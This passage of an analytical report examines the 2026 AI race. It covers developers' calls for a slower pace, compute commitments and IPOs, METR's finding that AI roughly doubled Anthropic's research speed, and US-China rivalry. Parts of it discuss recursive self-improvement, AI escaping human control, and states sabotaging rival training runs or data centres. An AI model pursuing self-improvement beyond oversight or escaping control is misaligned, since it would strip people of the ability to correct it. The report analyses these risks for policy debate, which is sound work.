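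There is also some evidence of sincerity. The 267 people who signed the July statement anonymously got no public credit. Altman said in an interview released on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, although companies also postpone share sales for financial reasons. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did. None of this rules out the other motives, because a chief executive who fears AI may also prefer to help write the rules.

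David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the industry they regulate. This test can't distinguish a company that wants to capture its regulator from one that is frightened of AI, because neither will slow down alone if it expects its rivals, including those in China, to carry on. A better sign of sincerity would be support for a binding rule that burdens the company more than it burdens its rivals.

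Sincere alarm seems to best explain the content of the summer's warnings, because they appeared before the political pressure peaked and included admissions unflattering to the companies. Politics probably explains much of the timing in September. Protecting a lead is the weakest explanation for the four endorsements as a group, since not all four companies were in the lead, but it is still fair to ask whether that motivated Anthropic.

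### What happened to the pace

Developers showed signs of restraint before the endorsements. In August Siegler compared frontier AI development to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, and OpenAI had paused development of some models while it investigated how they might misbehave. The companies had no formal agreement to do any of this.

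The developers kept competing after 12 September. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. Eight weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set the current record on Epoch AI's capability index. In early December the developers were still discussing what a common limit on capabilities should measure.

The November release didn't break a promise. Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing, and the step he took alone was to let evaluators in. The new record also doesn't prove that the companies ignored their own advice, because they might have moved even faster without it. Release counts are public, but Amodei's warning was mostly about unreleased models, and only a developer's staff and the outsiders it admits can see how quickly those are improving.

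## Commercial pressures that push companies to move faster

A developer can sincerely think that AI is moving too fast and still need to keep up with its rivals to pay its bills. On 26 October 2026, six weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. It told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for the computing power it had promised to buy.

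### Computing bills and the cost of falling behind

AI developers book computing power years before they know how much customers will want. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It owes much of that money no matter how little its customers use. Leases on computer chips could take the total to $750 billion.

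Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 2% of the $475 billion.

So far, sales have grown fast enough to keep up. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports another $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter and $131 billion in cash. But even at the third-quarter rate, $475 billion is about seven years of revenue, and Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

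Pausing research might save money at first. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it trained less, it could sell some of the spare capacity. But once a rival that had kept training released a better model, Anthropic would lose customers while its bills stayed the same. The commitments therefore make it much more expensive to slow down alone than to slow down with everyone else. A joint slowdown could still hurt companies if it left the industry with more computing power than customers wanted.

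OpenAI has less income to cover its spending commitments. It lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion and has committed about $600 billion to infrastructure up to 2030, according to Quartz (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Pressure as Its IPO Timeline Slips Further* (2026) reported that the research firm PitchBook, which also counts longer-term deals, put the total above $1.15 trillion in May. OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans can both succeed if the market grows enormously, but if it grows less, each company will need to win customers from the other.

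### Selling shares, or waiting

Developers can also pay these bills with investors' money. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, raised a record $75 billion by going public in June. Anthropic broke that record on 19 November by raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

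Public shareholders may press a company to put growth ahead of caution, but Anthropic's shareholders have little power to force it to do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. The law also requires Anthropic to balance profit against its stated public benefit. Shareholders can still sell their shares, though, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the wealth of employees who own shares.

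Altman gave shareholder pressure as a reason not to take OpenAI public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him saying in a September interview that the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". But OpenAI had financial reasons to delay well before then. In May, PitchBook judged a 2026 sale unrealistic. In June, OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 after SpaceX's shares jumped and then fell sharply. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* (2026) attributes the talk of delay to worries about the stock market and OpenAI's growing losses. The idea of waiting probably didn't come from safety concerns, though they may have settled the decision.

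Waiting to go public also puts an AI company at a competitive disadvantage. Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* (2026) argued that the first AI company to go public would set the standard for how investors judged the next. When OpenAI sells shares, investors will be able to compare its losses with Anthropic's reported third-quarter operating margin of 11%.

### What pay offers show about a lead

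A leading developer has an advantage in hiring because it can offer researchers the newest models to work with and shares that may rise in value. Those researchers then help it stay ahead. A company that falls behind risks losing the people it needs to catch up, which is another reason not to slow down when its rivals don't.

Researchers don't always move to the leading company. In 2025, OpenAI lost dozens of them to Meta and Thinking Machines, which were both behind it. A company that is behind can attract researchers by offering more money. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how common such offers were.

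A company could make an offer that large without believing that the winner of the race will take everything. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $19.4 billion a year on computing for research. A researcher whose ideas made that spending 1% more productive would save the company about $194 million a year. Pay on this scale shows how expensive research has become, but it is weak evidence of what companies think a permanent lead would be worth.

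### How easily customers switch

A business that uses a model through an API can often try a rival's model within days. Moving everything takes longer, because the business has to rewrite instructions, repeat its security checks and retrain staff. Many businesses also have little reason to leave. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic's customers from a year earlier had since increased their total spending by at least 40%, even counting those who had cut back or left. Some of those customers could still have been sending much of their new work to a rival.

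A rival's release may have contributed to slower growth at Anthropic in the third quarter. Revenue grew by 45% over the previous quarter. Together with the half-year total, that figure implies that revenue had grown by almost 150% the quarter before. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on users' dislike of several of Anthropic's models and partly on how impressive OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was. Rules about keeping customers' data also put some people off one of Anthropic's models, and business may be slower in summer. It is not known how much of the slowdown was due to Astra.

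Anthropic's sales still rose, so it seems to have lost growth more than existing business to OpenAI's release. That is still serious for a company that is counting on growth to pay its fixed bills. Slower growth also affects the next model. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a cycle in which revenue pays for computing power, which produces better models and then more revenue. A developer with a disappointing model therefore has a reason to replace it quickly, before lost sales reduce what it can spend on research.

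### How rivals copy a lead

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs, such as a rival model's answers to thousands of questions. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University showed that this could be cheap. They used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples for less than $500, then spent under $100 on computing to train a small Meta model on them. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than the original Meta model.

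A copy made this way usually performs worse than the original, especially on tasks that the collected answers don't cover. It can still be good enough to take customers who don't need the best model. The original developer can ban suspicious accounts and hide some of its model's reasoning, but imitators can still learn from the answers it sells to the public.

Open-weight models make copying even easier, since rivals can build on them directly. They also push prices down. Todd expects the price of AI to fall below its value to customers because of "fierce competition from open source". Even when open-weight models are several months behind the best ones, they limit what rival developers can charge for ordinary work.

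### When a better model speeds up research

So far developers have sold their better models, but they can also use them to build the next ones. If that works well enough, a small lead could grow into a large one. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals without it.

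Whether this helps the leader depends on who speeds up. Suppose two companies each make one unit of progress a month, and the leader is three units ahead. If AI doubles the speed of both, the leader is still three units ahead, but the follower now needs only six weeks to cover them instead of three months. If AI doubles only the leader's speed, the gap grows to 15 units within a year. The leader might benefit more because it can use its best model before anyone else. But followers can also speed up their research, with their own models or with ones they buy or download.

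Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is becoming a capable research assistant. In one test, each new model has to make training code run faster. In May 2025 a Claude model roughly tripled the speed, and by April 2026 an unreleased one made the code run about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Research as a whole doesn't speed up by the same amount, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

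Anthropic reported that its engineers were adding eight times as much code as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, used models to estimate that this means each researcher gets more than twice as much done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed, and the assumption about quality is doubtful because Anthropic thinks the code count overstates the gain.

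### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 staff interviews. The team also studied internal data on test scores, training, computing power and staff numbers. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work.

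METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said a true figure of about 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

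Unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress was steady apart from one big jump, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Public models alone could still support that explanation. Mowshowitz mentions that some specialists had expected a smaller speed-up, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

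METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

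The figure of two is uncertain. Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many tests, and research that is hard to grade may not have sped up as much. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress or tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. The 80% figure is even less certain, because it is a judgement about causes in a company where many things changed at once.

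Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the confidential details could speed up its competitors. That concern is reasonable, but the same details would help outsiders judge how close Anthropic is to recursive self-improvement, and rivals might be more willing to slow down if they could see them.

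Anthropic's public account had also been more reassuring than its private one. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

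METR's independence has limits too. It acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR can therefore report that Anthropic's capabilities are growing faster, but not whether its spending on safety is keeping up.

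### Does the first mover take everything?

OpenAI's early start with ChatGPT in 2022 did not secure a lasting lead in technology or sales. Three years later, the company declared a code red over Google's Gemini. The early start did help ChatGPT stay popular, and it still had a wider following than Gemini in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue was only about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, when OpenAI was far larger. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion, while OpenAI had reported about $2 billion a month, which would come to $12 billion over six months.

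People who expect the first mover to win everything can reply that humans did nearly all the research during most of those years, and that the next leader may be impossible to catch if AI takes over the research. Past evidence can't refute a claim about new conditions, but the year METR studied is a partial test. Anthropic's progress was speeding up, largely because of AI. If such help mostly favours the leader, Anthropic should have extended its lead. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the record on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic had its disappointing third quarter before retaking the record in November by five points.

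That looks more like several companies speeding up together than one pulling ahead. The test is imperfect because public rankings leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic may have been further ahead internally than its products suggested. AI also still needed a lot of human help. A gap that kept growing over several generations of models, including unreleased ones, would be a better sign that being first had become decisive.

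A company may hurry even if it thinks a permanent lead is unlikely. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the first developer to reach some level of AI will gain a permanent advantage worth $10 trillion. Raising its chance of being first by one percentage point then has an expected value of $10 billion. If hurrying increases the risk of a disaster, the company should subtract the expected harm, but it might ignore the part that falls on others.

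### Whether copying slows the race

A lead is worth less if rivals can copy it quickly. Suppose the best model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month until somebody matches it. A 12-month lead would be worth $12 billion, and a four-month lead only $4 billion. Investors might eventually stop paying for advances that others can imitate cheaply, but the size of the computing commitments made by 2026 suggests they had not yet done so.

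The pressure on a developer to skip tests depends on how its rivals catch up. An imitator that relies on distillation can't start until it has access to the model. If a developer with a four-month lead over such an imitator holds its model back for a month of extra testing, it gets its income a month later but keeps the full lead. A rival building an equally good model independently won't wait, so the same month of testing would use up a quarter of a four-month lead. Copying alone therefore gives a developer little reason to skip tests, while close rivals who do their own research give it a much stronger one.

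The leading American companies mostly compete in the second way, and they have to pay for computing whether a lead lasts four months or 12. As leads get shorter, each company needs a successful new model more often. For now, easy copying probably shortens this cycle more than it weakens the motive to race. In the longer run, it could mainly weaken the motive, if investors decide that a lead of a few months is not worth the cost.

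Copying also gives a developer a reason to keep its best model to itself. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, and the developer can still use it for research. If more companies did this, the public would see fewer releases even as internal development sped up.

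## Rivalry between the United States and China

Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and their governments are rivals too. That rivalry affects which chips companies can buy and sell, who gets military contracts, and how many safety rules lawmakers are willing to pass. A common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead.

### How the rivalry reaches companies

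In October 2022 the US government imposed export controls restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials had at first worried about misuse of AI in general, but by then they worried about what China might do if it reached AGI first. American chipmakers lose customers under the controls, but American AI developers benefit because their Chinese rivals have fewer or weaker chips.

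Governments also buy AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026, but *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) still describes American AI companies as central to national security work. A military that depends on these companies has its own reason to object if they slow down.

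The rivalry also discourages regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. The administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. David Sacks, who helped write the plan as Trump's AI adviser, later dared the laboratories to slow down on their own. With fewer legal limits on how quickly developers may release models, safety depends more on the developers' own caution.

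Companies have encouraged the view that the United States is in an AI race with China. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement and quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

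Anthropic also appeals to the Chinese threat, though it supports safety rules. Its co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told Congress that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined" with authoritarianism and that America had to prevail. This position serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. But in September 2025 the company turned away business by barring companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese ones. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said no other frontier developer had done so.

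### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

After the laboratory heads endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America would stay ahead. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The argument depends on three assumptions: China would keep going if America slowed, it would then overtake America, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of moving fast. China's foreign ministry made the first assumption more believable when it dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering".

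Some people who fear losing control of AI also want America to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought a close race would be the most dangerous, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other, and that a long American lead would leave time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the American government would choose to use the time that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people want.

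The argument from China also covers less than its supporters often suggest. It is strongest against a long American halt that China does not join, and much weaker against rules that require testing or transparency, because these cause little delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that the safety measures people are asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be far too low to change the conclusion.

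Slowing down might save time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, it causes less net delay than it seems to. This matters most for modest slowdowns, since avoiding a few lost months can't make up for a two-year delay.

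### How much of a lead a country can spend

Amodei partly accepts the argument that competition with China limits how much American companies can slow down. In a passage of *We Must Pace the Frontier* examined in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, he fears, those projects will pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps give China military dominance. He had used similar reasoning in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, saying that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making its systems safe.

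Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China and slow to half speed. If China keeps its pace, it closes the gap by half a month every month and catches up after a year. In that year, the Americans make the progress they would have made in six months at full speed, so they gain six extra months for safety work, which equals their lead. If they stopped completely, China would catch up after six months, and the Americans would still gain six months.

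The sum changes if China's speed changes. The table assumes the same six-month lead and American developers working at half speed.

| China's speed | Time until China draws level | Extra time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 6 months |
| A quarter slower | 24 months | 12 months |
| A quarter faster | 8 months | 4 months |

If Chinese laboratories depend on American ones, a slowdown in the United States might slow them too, whether or not China chose to slow down. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Laboratories that copy American models would have less to copy if American companies released new ones more slowly. *America First*, an online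 essay, therefore suggests that a coordinated American slowdown would probably slow foreign open models too. The essay relies on one researcher's rough estimate of where Moonshot's progress came from, so the size of the effect is a guess.

China might instead speed up if it saw a chance to take the lead. Amodei's limit on how much American developers can slow down also assumes that China would take no extra time for safety itself. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader can slow by exactly its lead when enmity is 1, meaning that each side considers a rival's victory as bad as an AI disaster, and by more when enmity is lower. If Chinese leaders feared an AI disaster more than an American victory, American developers could slow down by more than Amodei allows.

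Parrack thinks computing power is a better measure of America's lead over China than the few months by which its research is ahead. He puts this larger advantage at about nine to one, a little higher than the seven to one implied by Epoch AI's figures. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has around 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and would do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models. On that estimate, an American laboratory that had used up its whole lead could rebuild a six-month lead in about seven months.

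That makes a tie with China much less frightening, provided that the United States keeps its advantage in computing power and has time to use it. But China could pool its chips in one project or steal an American model. If AI research sped up very suddenly, even a brief Chinese lead might be hard to reverse. Parrack's argument works better for a slowdown now than for one just before AI takes over its own development.

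It is also unclear how much military advantage a lead on a capability index provides. Bauschard notes that drones need factories, minerals, engineers and energy as well as software, and that China could use weaker models in more places. He accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China could control it. That is a little unfair, because Amodei mentions both dangers. But Bauschard's question about how a lead of a few months would turn into military domination still needs an answer.

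### Chip controls and the rule on renting chips

Amodei sees chip controls as a way to make America's lead long enough to use. Anthropic has projected that tighter controls and a crackdown on copying could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the controls as half of a strategy that also involves building more computing power at home and with allies.

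Chinese executives have said that U.S. export controls on advanced chips hurt. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and that money had "never been the problem." In another interview, he said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem in May 2025. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* collects these remarks. They are consistent with the small share of the world's AI chips that China has received, though executives who want more state support might exaggerate a shortage.

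Export controls have weaknesses. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies, Chinese alternatives and the cost to American firms. Until November 2026, Chinese laboratories could also legally avoid the controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by parent companies there. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because American officials fear that some would end up in China.

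Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release improved on the last by as much as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast. But the government can still grant licences, so Moonshot may not lose all access. By early December the rule had been in force for only two weeks, too short to measure its effect.

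American policy is not consistently strict. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). A day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was no need for further limits on selling older Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press, 2026). The government had also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as evidence that even the US government has not always behaved as if it were in a race for superintelligence.

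Chip controls can also make a race more dangerous. In the paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a competitor that is behind takes the biggest risks when its technology is still good enough that taking them could win it the race. Chip controls that left China in that position could make it less careful, even while reducing its chance of winning.

### Do China's government and laboratories want the same thing?

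Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its "AI Plus" initiative of 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. Chan also notes that China's armed forces have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

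Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* mentions DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that talk about achieving AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. But Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China's lower spending could mean that it isn't racing as hard, or that it can't get the chips and money to race harder.

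Williams (2025), in The Washington Quarterly, gives a more alarming account, in which Xi Jinping is mobilising the Communist Party, cities and companies to outpace America in AI. This is compatible with Chan's view, because a government can badly want to beat America in AI while caring more about factories and weapons than about building a superintelligence first.

Chinese laboratories also publish many of their best models, which would make little sense if they were seeking a secret military advantage. Public evidence suggests that China's government wants AI to make the country richer, stronger and less dependent on America, and that a few Chinese companies also want AGI. A secret state project might leave little public evidence, so outsiders can't rule one out. But the argument that American companies would lose their lead to China if they slowed down doesn't require such a project, because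 DeepSeek or Alibaba could overtake them for commercial reasons.

Beijing's aims could also change. Singer expects Beijing to take a slowdown more seriously if Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. But Chinese leaders could decide that superintelligence is worth racing for because American leaders keep telling them it is.

### Why a race could endanger both countries

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race for superintelligence are reasons not to race. They accept that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and mainly want to survive. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence came as a sudden leap and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

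A rival that understood this would see the superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The state running the project could avoid such an attack only if its rival didn't understand the threat, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself.

Even if nobody attacked, an AI system able to overpower another superpower's army could also overpower the people who built it if they lost control of it. The sudden leap in capability that makes the advantage decisive also leaves them little time to learn how to control the system. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to end democracy at home.

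Katzke and Futerman therefore think both states should prefer mutual restraint if each can check that the other is holding back. Their argument is strong against people who want to race because they expect superintelligence to be all-powerful. It is weaker against people who expect AI to bring a large but gradual advantage, though they also have less reason to fear being a few months behind. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking partly because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That seems less likely in 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to ordinary customers.

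Rendall and colleagues agree about the dangers of war and loss of control, and add that America could race and lose. They see several ways in which a race could lead to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might think they would win. Countries losing ground might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would raise the stakes of any crisis there. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would deliberately attack the other's AI programme soon, since leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons.

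### Deterring a dash by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of attack could prevent a race. Wang is the executive who had told Trump two months earlier that America must win. The paper calls its idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. In their view, no state would try to gain dominance through AI because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project, starting with secret cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as bombing data centres.

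Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already close to this situation. They suggest that states keep it stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. They also want the United States to make more of its own chips and adopt AI widely in its economy and armed forces. They oppose attempts to gain total dominance, but not ordinary competition.

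Sabotage may not work well enough to deter anyone. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Deciding when sabotage is justified would also be hard. AI improves a little with every model, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear explosion, so a government would have to decide which training run had become a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that the problem of setting such thresholds has no neat technical solution.

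Deterrence of this kind also depends on each side being able to observe and sabotage the other's projects. Parrack wants American laboratories to use a slowdown to protect themselves from spies. That would make their models harder to steal, but it would also make a Chinese threat of sabotage less believable and Beijing less sure of what the laboratories were building.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

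Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for the atomic bomb as an example of the danger of not knowing how far along a rival is. The race began with a sensible fear that Germany would build the bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale bomb project. The Americans didn't know this and kept hurrying. In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far behind. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the American project because he feared a German bomb, left the next month. Almost everyone else carried on, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945.

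The missile gap was a mistaken belief about how many of an existing weapon the Soviet Union had. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number seems to have been about four. America still built more than 1,000 long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union responded with a large build-up of its own.

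In both cases, correcting the mistake didn't stop the race. By 1944 the atomic project had staff and factories, and there were new uses for the bomb. By 1961 politicians and the air force had promised more missiles. AI companies that have bought years of computing power for a race could find it just as hard to stop if they learned that China had never been trying to reach superintelligence.

People have also underestimated their rivals, so history doesn't show that fear of a rival is usually mistaken. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. More recently, DeepSeek's R1 surprised people who had thought China was further behind. A government that decided in advance to discount every warning would make the mistake of underestimating its rivals.

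### The warning about race rhetoric

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing. Working out how to govern a technology takes time and wide consultation, and people who believe they are in a race feel pressure to skip both. The talk could also start a real race by convincing each country that the other was trying to win. In a stag hunt, where each country prefers restraint only if it expects the other to show it too, an American official who calls for victory gives China a reason to expect less restraint from the United States. If China then speeds up, the official's call will seem justified.

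Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and compare the technology companies that spread it to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another.

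One objection to avoiding the word "race" is that the rivalry is real and would continue anyway. Xi Jinping's campaign to outpace America doesn't depend on what American executives call it, and a government that ignored the competition might neglect its defences. Chip controls probably worry the Chinese government more than any speech does.

That reply justifies discussing competition with China, but not the claim that China is racing for superintelligence, which the public evidence doesn't support. The difference matters when American companies ask China to slow down. Leicht and Singer say Beijing reacted with hostility to pacing partly because it fears that America wants to contain China's economy. In his essay, Amodei proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments but also promises to protect America's lead, so a Chinese official could reasonably read the essay as a proposal that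 China slow down and stay behind the United States.

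## Measuring who is ahead and how hard they are racing

How much American developers could slow down depends on how long their lead is, which nobody can measure directly. Outsiders usually compare the test scores of released models and estimate how many months of progress separate them. Judging how hard developers are racing is more difficult, because most of the evidence stays inside the companies.

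### How a capability index works

No single test can track AI models for long. Models in 2026 score nearly 100% on tests that were hard for GPT-4 in 2023, while GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on many tests that now separate the best models. Epoch AI's index therefore puts many tests on one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). The method adapts the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams.

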